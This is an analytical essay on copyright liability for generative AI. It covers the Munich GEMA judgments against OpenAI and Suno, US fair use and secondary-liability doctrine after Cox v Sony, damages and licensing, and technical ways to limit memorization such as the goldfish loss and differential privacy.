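The US decisions in favour of developers excuse training where the claimants did not show that the model produced substantial copies. They leave open whether fair use protects a developer whose model is shown to give users large parts of a protected work. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes growing agreement among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright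 Litigation* predicts that the pending cases will depend on whether models help create new expression or replace existing works by giving access to their protected content.

A court that finds regurgitation could treat the output as a separate use. The developer would then be liable for the lyrics its chatbot displayed, while the training could remain lawful. Alsup's order supports this approach, since he insisted on assessing different uses of different copies separately. The approach also fits how most people use chatbots, because reciting songs is a very small part of what they do.

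Alternatively, the court could count the outputs against the training, as the Munich judges did. Alsup's order also supports this approach, because he called the training copies especially reasonable when no infringing text had reached the public. A developer that copies a song and then supplies it to users can't make that argument for the song.

The second approach would not necessarily make the whole model unlawful. Judges assess fair use for the works at issue in the case, so the defence could fail for a song that Claude recites but succeed for one that it did not memorize. In Concord, this might require evidence about each of the 499 songs, which may be why Lee keeps asking about categories of output.

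The New York cases against OpenAI raise the same issue with news articles and books. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance argues that training is not transformative, that OpenAI is wrong to rely on Bartz and Kadrey, and that a working market for training licences already exists. Alsup held that authors have no right to such a market even if it develops, though he noted that another large technology company had soon reached a deal with a major publisher. More such deals would make lost licence fees easier to prove, but Chhabria's objection that it is circular to count those fees as market harm would still apply.

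Judge Stein also has the New York Times's 100 examples of GPT-4 repeating its articles, so he has far more evidence of regurgitation than Alsup or Chhabria had. He may still need a trial to decide the question, because the newspaper and OpenAI disagree about how much the prompts contributed to those results.

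## Who is responsible for the copy: user, provider or host

How much a prompt contributes to an output also affects who legally made the copy. Developers stress that a chatbot returns lyrics only when somebody asks for them. OpenAI told the Munich court that the user who wrote the prompt should be liable for an infringing output, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. On this view, a model is like a photocopier, whose owner does not infringe merely because a customer copies a book.

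Rightsholders reject the comparison between a model and a photocopier because a photocopier does not already contain the book. They argue that the provider is responsible for the copy because it chose the training data, trained the model, runs it and charges for it, while a user who asks for a song's chorus supplies none of the words.

A provider can also claim to be a host. A video platform stores what its users upload, and under EU law it is normally liable for an illegal upload only after learning about it. If outputs count as the users' content, a chatbot provider could claim the same protection.

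More than one party can be responsible. A user who posts a generated recording online communicates it to the public, regardless of who made the first copy. But none of the main cases is against a user, so the courts have only had to decide whether the provider is liable.

### Simple prompts in the Munich cases

In both GEMA cases, the Munich judges held the provider responsible because the prompts were simple. Conventus Law sets out the fuller reasons they gave in the Suno judgment. For the reproduction right, the judges asked who controlled the making of the copy. They found that Suno did, and that its users merely triggered the outputs. They contrasted Suno with a recording device, where the user makes the copy, and with a sales platform that plays a passive role.

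German law lets people make some copies for private use. If the users had made the recordings, Suno could have argued that many were lawful private copies. But the court held that Suno made them itself, commercially, so the exception did not apply.

On communication to the public, Suno argued that it was only an intermediary. Under EU case law, an intermediary can be liable if it plays a central role and acts intentionally. The judges thought they did not need to apply these criteria to a direct infringer such as Suno, which decisively influenced the outputs through its training and infrastructure. They also found that Suno met the criteria in any case. Its control over the model's design and training data gave it a central role, and its control over the algorithm showed intent, even if it did not know about particular songs.

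The finding of direct infringement depends on the model having memorized the work and reproducing it in response to open prompts. Conventus Law infers that courts would treat a provider as an intermediary if its model returned a work only after prompts that steered it toward that work. Such a provider could still be liable, but a court would have to establish its central role and intent.

The source of the protected expression explains this distinction better than decisive influence, which the judges relied on. The melody of "Atemlos" came from Suno's model, not from the prompts. Decisive influence does not fully explain the distinction because a provider's training and infrastructure influence every output, including those that a user steers.

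The High Court in London took a similar view in the trade mark part of Getty Images v Stability AI. It held Stability, not the users, responsible for the watermarks in generated pictures, because whoever trains the model controls whether it is trained on watermarked pictures.

### From a bare title to pasted lyrics

Suppose a chatbot without web search has memorized the 200-token lyrics of an invented song, "Winter Ferry". In each row of the table, the chatbot returns the complete lyrics.

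| Prompt | Tokens the model has to supply | Likely responsibility under the Munich reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The title alone | 200 | Provider |
| The title, with a request for the lyrics | 200 | Provider |
| The first line (8 tokens), with a request to continue | 192 | Probably the provider |
| The first half (100 tokens), with a request to continue | 100 | Probably the provider, for the second half |
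| A long instruction that gets round the chatbot's filter, then a request for the lyrics | 200 | Unclear |
| Twenty rounds of corrections, such as "put a lighthouse in line three", until the text matches | Depends on the corrections | Increasingly the user |
| All the lyrics, with a request to repeat them | 0 | Probably the user |

Only the second row closely matches facts that a court has decided. A request for the lyrics of a named song aims at a particular result, as steering does, but the Munich judges considered it simple. Responsibility therefore seems to depend on how much of the protected content the user supplies, not how precisely the user identifies the song.

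Responsibility is harder to assign when a user deliberately writes a prompt to get round a filter, because the model still supplies every word. A court would hold the provider responsible if it looked only at the source of the words, but it might blame the user if it asked who brought about the copy. The Munich judges placed the risk of memorization on the provider, which suggests that they would lean towards holding the provider responsible here too.

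Responsibility may also differ between parts of one output. If GEMA had also sued over the lyrics it entered into Suno's generator, Suno could have argued more convincingly that GEMA was responsible for that part of the recording.

### Why Suno was not a host

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out.

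The Munich court held that this protection covers content that users store, not a provider's own content, and that the provider must play a passive role. Suno offers the model and the application together, and it generated the recordings itself. PPC Land explains that the prompts did not predetermine the model's output, so the court did not regard the recordings as third-party information that Suno merely passed on.

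The refusal therefore depends on the same finding about simple prompts. If a user pasted a whole article into a chatbot and the service saved the conversation, the provider would have a better claim to be a host for that article. A video platform would also have a better claim if a user uploaded a recording made with Suno.

Even if a hosting defence succeeds, Article 6(4) leaves national courts free to order the service to end an infringement. In May 2026, another chamber of the Munich court relied on this provision in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results.

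### Google's AI Overviews

Two Munich publishers sued Google because its AI overviews falsely linked them to subscription scams. The case concerned their reputation, not copyright, but it also addressed who is responsible for generated text. Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying third-party information, and so was liable only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content (Munich Regional Court I, 2026).

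PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains the three grounds. The overviews presented the search results in their own words and structure, with headings and advice that the sources did not contain. They also made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers would have had little legal protection if Google had been liable only for obvious violations, because they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

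Google relied on earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice that search engines need not check pages in advance. That court had reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges replied that people can manage without generated summaries, and that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting the websites. They also rejected the argument that readers should check the links themselves.

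The first two grounds are weaker when a chatbot copies an article word for word, because both the words and the claims are in the source. A provider could then compare the answer to a search extract. But the publisher of the copied article has nobody else to sue, since the linked website is its own. When a model reproduces memorized lyrics, it generates the text without fetching a page, so the provider cannot say it was only displaying someone else's website.

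In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trade mark claim over AI summaries that compared its products with cheaper imitations. According to Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026), the court found that Google did not steer the summaries' content and only created the technical conditions for presenting third-party content. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that Google alone controls the algorithms and is responsible for the result.

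Part of the difference comes from trade mark law, under which a company infringes a mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz notes that the summaries also differed, since those in Berlin largely kept to what the ordinary search results showed, while those in Munich contained invented accusations.

### The Advocate General's test

In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar examines the provider's responsibility separately from whether an answer copies an article. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would hold the provider responsible if the infringing acts are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

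The second situation resembles the one covered by the Court's 2021 test for video and file-sharing platforms in *YouTube and Cyando*. Szpunar's approach therefore gives a chatbot provider a way to avoid responsibility for occasional infringing answers. The Munich judges, however, did not make Suno's direct liability depend on whether it had taken reasonable precautions.

Suppose a chatbot would give 10,000 infringing answers a month without safeguards, and its filters stop 95% of them. If the remaining 500 came from simple prompts, the Munich approach would make the provider responsible for all of them. Under Szpunar's test, the provider might be responsible for none, if the judges considered the filters effective and infringement was not part of its business model. Szpunar does not say what success rate counts as effective.

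Szpunar remarked that Google seems to have appropriate measures in place, which Schrepel lists. This suggests that Szpunar does not consider infringing answers inherent in Gemini's business model. Infringement would be more clearly inherent in a service that promised readers the full text of paywalled articles.

### Volitional conduct in the United States

A direct infringer can be liable under US law even if it did not know it was infringing. Courts therefore require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must directly cause the copy. In 1995 a federal judge in California ruled that the internet access provider Netcom did not directly infringe when its computers automatically copied a user's posts.

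The appeals court in New York applied this requirement to the cable company Cablevision in 2008, in the same ruling that covered its 1.2-second buffers. Cablevision offered a remote video recorder that ran on machines at its own premises. The court held that customers made the recordings when they pressed the button, because the system carried out their commands automatically.

A chatbot also responds automatically, which helps developers. But the New York court noted that Cablevision had less control over these recordings than over its video-on-demand service, for which it selected each programme. In a 2014 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia similarly distinguished a copy shop, where customers choose what to copy, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers.

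A chatbot has features of both a copy shop and a video-on-demand service. Its developer assembles the training corpus but rarely picks individual songs, and does not decide which of them the model will memorize. Yet a user who asks for lyrics can get only what training put into the weights. Video on demand is therefore the better comparison for a simple request, and would lead to the same result as in Munich, while the copy shop is the better comparison when the user pastes in the text.

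In VHT v Zillow (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that, to be directly liable for infringement, a website operator must have exercised control beyond the general operation of its site, selected the material, or instigated the copying. Rightsholders can argue that an AI developer selects the material when it assembles the training corpus. Developers can reply that choosing millions of works for training is not the same as choosing one for an answer.

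Anthropic argued against the music publishers in January 2024 that the publishers' own prompts had caused Claude to output the lyrics. No US court appears to have decided whether the user or the provider of a generative model performs the volitional act of copying. The argument does not apply to the copies in the training corpus, because the developer makes those itself.

### Secondary liability after Cox v Sony

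If the user is the direct infringer, a rightsholder can still try to hold the provider secondarily liable, but the rightsholder must first show that a user infringed. Outputs that the rightsholder's own investigators generate may not be enough, because a copyright owner does not infringe its own rights.

Judge Eumi Lee at first dismissed the music publishers' secondary infringement claims against Anthropic because the publishers had not identified infringing users, but she later let more detailed claims proceed. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed news publishers' contributory infringement claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed. He found it plausible that users had infringed and that the companies knew or had reason to know about it.

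The Supreme Court changed the law on contributory liability in Cox v Sony on 25 March 2026. Record labels had sued an internet access provider for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court set aside that sum but upheld the finding of contributory liability, which the Supreme Court reversed.

The Court held that a provider is responsible for its users' infringement only if it intends them to use its service to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

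| Route to liability | What the rightsholder must show | Position of a chatbot provider after Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The provider's own volitional act made the copy | Unchanged |
| Contributory, through knowledge | The provider knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it | No longer enough |
| Contributory, through inducement | The provider encouraged users to infringe | Liable if, for example, it advertised the infringing use |
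| Contributory, through a tailored service | The service has no substantial lawful use | Hard to prove for a general chatbot |
| Vicarious infringement | The provider could supervise the users and profited directly from the infringement | Not decided in Cox |

Stein's reasoning about knowledge would therefore no longer be enough to support the contributory claims against OpenAI. The publishers would need evidence of inducement or a tailored service. The same applies to the music publishers' claim that Anthropic knowingly contributed to its users' infringement. Their allegation that Anthropic profited is more relevant to vicarious liability.

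A chatbot provider can supervise its users far more closely than an internet access provider, because it processes every prompt on its servers and can filter the answers. Direct profit from infringement may be harder to prove. The appeals court in Cox rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, and many chatbot subscriptions work the same way. The music publishers would have a stronger claim if they could show that access to lyrics attracted paying users.

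Before Cox, a developer that blamed its users for direct infringement made it easier to bring a contributory claim against itself. Now it may defeat both the direct and the contributory claim, leaving rightsholders with only a vicarious claim or lawsuits against individual users. The unresolved question of volition is therefore more important than before.

US law also has a hosting protection for material stored at a user's direction. A provider that relied on it for generated text would face an objection similar to the one that defeated Suno, but courts do not appear to have decided this question either.

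### Businesses that build on another company's model

Many businesses offer their own chatbot or app but rent the model from a developer. None of the main cases has decided who is responsible for the outputs in that arrangement. The developer chose the training data and trained the model, while the business designs the app, often adds standing instructions and web sources, and presents the answers to its customers. Suno did all of this itself, so the Munich judges did not have to divide responsibility.

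An EU ruling that the Munich court cited against Suno may help developers here. Ocilion, decided in 2023, concerned a company that supplied the hardware and software for an online video recorder to a commercial customer. The Court of Justice held that the company did not itself communicate the recorded programmes to the public, even if it knew that viewers might use the recorder without the rightsholders' permission. A developer could argue that it likewise only supplies technology. However, a model may come with memorized songs, whereas the recorder did not come with the programmes.

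A business that rents a model can argue that it did not train the model and cannot change the weights. But it can usually filter the answers, so it might have to show effective countermeasures if courts applied Szpunar's test to it. The AI Overviews ruling is also a risk if the business presents generated text as its own answer, although Google, unlike the business, controlled its whole system.

A business that publishes an output is more clearly liable. If it uses a generated tune in an advertisement and the tune copies a protected song, the business itself has published the copy. Some developers promise to cover their customers' costs in copyright disputes, subject to conditions. This determines which company pays in the end, but it does not stop the rightsholder from suing the customer.

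### Publishers of open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over the prompts, the filters and the computers that run the model. If the weights are not a copy of any protected work, the developer is then harder to sue over outputs, because someone else generates them. In the United States, Cox protects the developer from contributory liability unless it encourages infringement or its model has no substantial lawful use. Vicarious liability is also unlikely, because the developer cannot supervise people who run the model on their own computers.

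If a model's weights are a copy of a protected work, whoever publishes them could infringe even if no one generates an output. Uploading the file would reproduce the work, and each download would create another copy. US law also gives copyright owners the right to distribute copies, so a claimant might not need to rely on secondary liability.

GEMA lost its claim about on-demand access against Suno, but the same kind of claim might succeed in Germany against a publisher of open weights, because people can download the weights whenever they choose. The publisher could reply that users might still need many attempts to generate a protected song. The Munich court has not decided this point. Its ruling on offering a model concerned access through Suno's own interface.

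A website that stores weights uploaded by other developers is much closer to an ordinary host than Suno was. It could invoke Article 6 of the Digital Services Act until it learned that a particular model contained protected works. To check a complaint, its staff would need to run extraction tests or rely on the rightsholder's evidence, because they could not find the works by opening the file. No court has decided what such a website must do when the developer disputes the rightsholder's evidence.

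## Where the copy is made, what courts order and what it costs

A copyright owner, such as a songwriter, has a separate right in each country, and each right covers only what happens there. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access in a third, so a court may have to judge each step under a different law.

In London, it helped Stability AI that Getty had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Getty dropped that claim, so the judge never decided whether the training was lawful. A&O Shearman think the ruling offers some comfort to British companies that build apps on models trained abroad, provided the models do not store or reproduce protected works. The Court of Appeal listed Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The appeal concerns the imported model, not the training.

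Suno also trained its model abroad, yet GEMA won on the training as well as on what happened in Germany:

| Act | Place | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings to train the model | United States | US | Infringement, with no fair use |
| Keeping the model on servers | Germany | German | Reproduction |
| Offering the generator to users | Germany | German | Communication to the public |
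| Generating the six recordings | Germany | German | Reproduction and communication to the public |

### The servers in Germany

Suno hosts its website in the United States but keeps its model on some edge servers in Germany. These machines are close to German users, so they can respond quickly. The court found that the model's weights contained the songs, so keeping the model on those servers put a copy in Germany. OpenAI likewise ran ChatGPT from several places in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany.

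A provider could move its model off German servers and accept slower responses. German law would then not cover the copy in the weights, but German users would still receive the outputs, and their devices make a temporary copy of each one. The provider would also still be offering the service in Germany. The court mentioned the German servers in its reasoning on that point too, so a provider without any could make a new argument, though probably not a strong one. Blocking German users would be much safer.

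### US training before a German court

German courts can normally hear a claim against a foreign company over infringement in Germany. To rule on copying in the United States, LG München I (2026) relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act. Under this section, a society such as GEMA must sue where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If several courts qualify, it can bring all its claims against the same infringer in one of them.

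The rule in section 131 goes back to a 1962 bill, whose drafters were thinking of event organisers who travelled from town to town and played music without a licence. The Munich judges extended it to infringements abroad. German courts usually derive their international jurisdiction from the rules on local venue, and section 131 does not require every infringement to have taken place in Germany.

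Suno objected that the section does not cover events entirely outside Germany, and there is a good argument for this. The section lets a society choose between courts that have jurisdiction under the section itself, and a German statute cannot give jurisdiction to a court in Massachusetts. On that reading, all the courts it refers to must be German. The judges added that the case had close links to Germany, because GEMA and most of the songwriters are German and the US and German infringements are connected. Those links show that the result is reasonable, but they do not give the court jurisdiction over events abroad if Suno's reading of the section is correct.

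Reed Smith (2026) points out that record labels and music publishers cannot use this route. If a higher court ruled that GEMA cannot use it either, the findings on training in the US would be overturned, but those on the model and the outputs would stand, because Suno never disputed the court's jurisdiction over acts in Germany.

The order bars Suno from copying the songs for training "within the territory of the United States of America", in Bristows' translation. Bristows describe this as extraterritorial effect. The order does cover conduct abroad, but the judges noted that a state may enforce judgments only on its own territory or with the other state's consent. They could fine Suno for training in the United States, but US courts generally do not collect foreign fines. The deterrent effect of a fine therefore depends on how much Suno values its business and assets in Germany.

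### The orders against OpenAI and Suno

The two sets of orders are similar. LG München I set out the earlier one in November 2025:

| | OpenAI | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Reproducing the nine lyrics in its models; reproducing them or making them available in outputs | Copying the six works for training in the US; storing them in a model in Germany; offering such a model there; reproducing or communicating altered versions in outputs |
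| Disclosure | Extent of the infringements and revenue from them, since 30 November 2022 for the US company and 14 December 2023 for the Irish one | The same for four works, since 1 July 2023 for acts in Germany and with no start date for US training |
| Damages | Owed, amount still open | Owed for four works, amount still open |
| Penalty for each breach of a ban | Fine of up to €250,000, or detention of up to six months | Same |
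| Security for enforcing the bans early | €200,000 for each of two | €150,000 for each of four |
| Security for early disclosure | €40,000 | €70,000, which also covers the ruling on damages |

GEMA had no agreement with one of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Under German law, a co-author does not need the others' consent to demand that an infringement stop, so for those two songs GEMA sought only bans.

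The fines go to the state, not to GEMA. In both cases, once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the orders in a quarter-page notice in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at the defendant's expense.

Neither judgment was final at last report. King (2026), writing on the day of the Suno ruling, described it as not yet enforceable. However, the written judgment allows GEMA to enforce it during an appeal if GEMA provides security, which would be €600,000 for all four bans.

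GEMA may still prefer to wait. A claimant in Germany that enforces a judgment early and then loses the appeal must compensate the other side for the resulting losses, which could far exceed the security. OpenAI had asked for a much larger security, based on the profit it would lose by switching off its models for the roughly 18 months until an appeal hearing. The judges refused because OpenAI had itself said that it could train a new model in six months, and it had supported its estimate of lost profit only with a flat percentage of its margin on subscriptions.

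### Complying when the song is in the weights

A website that hosts an infringing song can delete the file. Developers have no dependable way of removing one work from a model's weights (the next section covers the methods they have tried). That leaves four main options:

- **Withdraw the model from Germany.** This complies with the German bans at once but costs the provider its German customers.
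- **Train a replacement.** The new model must not memorize the songs, which is easiest to ensure by leaving them out of the corpus.
- **Filter prompts and outputs.** A good filter can stop users from getting the songs but leaves them in the weights. GEMA made this objection to Suno's filters.
- **Buy a licence.** The provider can then keep the model, if GEMA agrees to terms that cover it.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. Replacing a model does not necessarily free a company from a ban, because German courts also apply the ban to later conduct that is essentially the same. If a newer model had memorized the same lyrics, GEMA could ask for a fine without starting a new lawsuit.

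OpenAI asked for a six-month grace period. The court refused because GEMA had sent OpenAI a warning letter in November 2024, leaving it a year to train a replacement. The court also rejected OpenAI's request to pay compensation instead of obeying the ban. German copyright law allows this only if the infringer was not at fault and compliance would cause it disproportionate harm. The judges considered OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorization since the 2021 study by Carlini and co-authors, one of whom worked for OpenAI when the study came out.

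The judges accepted that no higher court had settled the law on memorization, but held that a company acting on a disputed view of the law takes the risk of being wrong. That rule is strict, because no court had ruled on the question when OpenAI trained these models, but it follows the general German approach to legal mistakes.

For the US training, the judges had to apply the American test for a permanent injunction, which leaves them more discretion. The claimant must show irreparable harm that money cannot compensate, and the court weighs the burden on each side and the public interest. The judges held that GEMA met the test because nobody could predict how often Suno's model would output the songs in future. Suno argued that money would be enough because GEMA was willing to sell a licence. The judges disagreed because a licence also limits duration, territory and type of use. An American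 judge could easily disagree with them, since a rightsholder that sells such licences has already accepted money for this kind of use.

A US court can also order the destruction of infringing copies. If it found that a model's weights were a copy, it could in principle order the model destroyed, which would cost far more than most awards of damages. The Munich orders do not require the destruction of a model.

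### Damages in Germany and the United States

German law sets no fixed damages per work. A claimant can seek damages based on its own loss, the infringer's profit, or the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. King reports that GEMA wants an appropriate share of Suno's subscription revenue for its members.

That share could be tiny for only four works. If, for example, a fair licence for the whole training corpus would have cost €100 million and the corpus held 5 million recordings, an equal split would give each recording €20, or €80 for all four. GEMA could answer that hits the model memorized and reproduced for users are worth far more than the average recording. Even so, the bans may well cost Suno more than the damages.

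In the United States, a rightsholder can choose statutory damages instead of proving its loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify, the rightsholder must normally have registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of publication.

The 499 songs in Concord v Anthropic show how wide the range is. The second column applies if every song qualifies and Anthropic loses on all of them. The third applies if fair use protects the training, so that Anthropic is liable only for 50 songs that Claude reproduced for users.

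| Award per song | All 499 songs | Only 50 songs |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $374,250 | $37,500 |
| $30,000 | $14.97 million | $1.5 million |
| $150,000 | $74.85 million | $7.5 million |

A court awards one sum per work, however often the defendant infringed it. If Claude showed the same lyrics to a million users, the range for that work would stay the same, although the judge or jury could pick a higher amount within it. How much a developer might owe therefore depends mainly on how many different works the claimants can include. The $3 billion in the publishers' second suit is about the maximum award for 20,000 songs.

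At the minimum of $750 per work, damages for the 10.8 million works in the New York litigation would come to $8.1 billion. The number of awards could be much smaller, because many works may not meet the registration rule and all parts of a compilation count as one work under the statute.

### The Bartz settlement

This arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic settled with the authors in Bartz. It agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion, as PPC Land reported, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The deal covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. At trial, statutory damages could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion, the maximum for wilful infringement.

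The money was for the pirated copies, so $3,100 is not a standard price for a memorized book. The authors kept their claims over infringing outputs, and Anthropic did not get a licence for future training.

The authors in Bartz could identify the pirated books from lists of downloaded files. A memorization claim would be harder to bring on this scale because it needs separate evidence for each book.

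### Licences and settlements

Several music companies have made deals with the developers they were suing, or with their competitors:

- Warner Music settled its US lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and licensed its catalogue for new Suno models.
- Universal Music reached a licensing deal with Udio, another music generator.
- BMG, a German music company, agreed a licence with Suno in August 2026, shortly after the Munich judgment.

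There is little evidence that the Munich rulings led to these deals. The Warner deal came in the same month as the OpenAI judgment, but it ended an American lawsuit. BMG and Suno announced theirs within three weeks of the Suno judgment, but they had probably begun negotiating before the ruling. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in Massachusetts when the Munich court ruled.

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says the Suno judgment confirms that AI providers need a licence and must pay creators appropriately. GEMA also sells such licences. Eight days before the ruling, it launched PLAI, a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres. Reed Smith reports that PLAI already had its first customer and that the licence covers both the compositions and the recordings. Developers need rights to both, which often have different owners. For example, a label's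 permission to train on a recording of "Rasputin" would not settle GEMA's claim for the people who wrote the song.

A licence also does not guarantee that everyone involved in a recording gets paid. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the companies had neither paid the musicians who played on the recordings licensed in their AI deals nor told them about the deals.

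## What the rulings reward when a model is trained

Developers can try to keep protected works out of a model's weights by removing duplicates, changing the training loss or adding noise during training. Or they can accept some memorization and use filters to stop the text from reaching users. Unlearning, which alters a finished model, is meant to remove a work from the weights but sometimes only hides it. The courts disagree about whether a copy in the weights matters by itself, so their rulings favour different methods.

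### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text most readily, so developers start by removing repeats from the training data. According to the research review in *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting passages repeated word for word made models reproduce about ten times less training text. Such repeats made up 6.7% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 18.6% of the news collection RealNews.

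Exact matching misses pages that carry the same song with different line breaks or a wrong word. *Merlin* cites a 2024 study in which such near-duplicates added about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. Developers look for them by comparing short fingerprints of documents. For *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a mathematics dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, the chance that the software would match two documents was

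1 − (1 − S¹³)²⁰

where S is the share of their 24-character fragments that the documents have in common. The chance is 99.7% at S = 0.9, 68% at 0.8 and under 3% at 0.6. A lyrics page and a long forum thread that quotes the song have little text in common overall, so this method would keep both.

*FOLD* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates also lowers training costs and helps models generalize, so developers would have good reason to do it even without copyright law. The main difficulty is searching very large collections that keep growing.

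### Leaving tokens out of the training loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed skipping some tokens when training adjusts the weights. The model still uses a skipped token as context for later ones, but it never learns to predict that token from the passage. The "goldfish loss" is

−(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

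where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens kept.

To recite the passage later, the model has to guess every skipped token, and after a wrong guess its output usually departs from the original. In the researchers' illustration, a model that gives each of 256 tokens a probability of 0.999 has a 77% chance of reciting them all. If training skipped every third token and the model gives those tokens a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to 1%. The software decides whether to skip a token based on the tokens just before it, so that it skips the same ones whenever the passage appears. Otherwise, the model would learn the missing tokens from another copy.

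Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with normal training, and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a separate experiment, skipping tokens barely changed scores on standard benchmarks, but the model had to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

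Later work suggests that skipping far fewer tokens can be enough. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped only 2%. After training on the same texts 128 times, a normal 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most of them, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the method to further training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and also found a large reduction in memorization.

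The largest test is *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss public project that used the goldfish loss to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers planted books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, in the corpus up to 128 times. On average, the model reproduced these books hardly better than Gutenberg texts it was not trained on. But it reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages largely intact, all from classics such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many copies of these classics with different formatting, and the formatting changed which tokens the loss skipped. Popular lyrics could cause the same problem.

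Skipping tokens during training may also fail to stop a model from memorizing very short passages. If training skips 2% of tokens at random, about two thirds of 20-token passages contain no skipped token. Twenty tokens is about 15 words, the length of one infringing passage in the OpenAI case. In the Apertus tests, however, the longest unbroken match averaged only about 1% of a 500-token passage, so this weakness had little effect on the average result.

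### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss comes with no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any single training item can influence the model. A training method T satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set M of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ M] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To provide this protection, the software limits how far each item can shift the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment.

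*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization. But the model scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

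Noise can also make a model less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model on new Wikipedia articles, including some about AI, and then asked it to write about the same topics. For the AI topics, an automated check found that 37.7% of its claims were correct after normal training and 31.6% after training with noise (ε = 8), which was no better than before it was trained on the articles.

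Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each training item, not each work. With ε = 2, one item can change a probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7, apart from δ. If a song appears in seven items, the limit rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and with hundreds of copies the guarantee offers almost no protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that differential privacy protects users who do not themselves cause the copying. Because the guarantee applies per item, the proof requires that no two training items derive from the same protected work.

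### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set a limit on outputs instead. They compare a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

where Δ measures, in bits, how far apart the two models' output probabilities are. With the strictest version of Δ, it follows that

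p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(copy of C | x)

Suppose a safe model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each token of a 200-token song. Its chance of producing the song is 2⁻²⁰⁰. If k is 50, the other model's chance is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴⁵. If k is 200, the limit is 1, so the guarantee provides no protection.

Developers can meet the definition by splitting the corpus so that each work is in only one half, training a model on each half, and favouring outputs to which both models assign high probability. The definition allows the weights to contain copies. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could encode its entire training set and still comply, provided it never outputs anything similar.

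Cohen proves that the definition has another gap, because its limit applies to each prompt separately. If a model is built to exploit this, a user can recover k bits with every prompt, so four prompts at 50 bits each could reveal the 200-bit song. The proof concerns a worst case, and Cohen accepts that the method may still give useful protection in practice.

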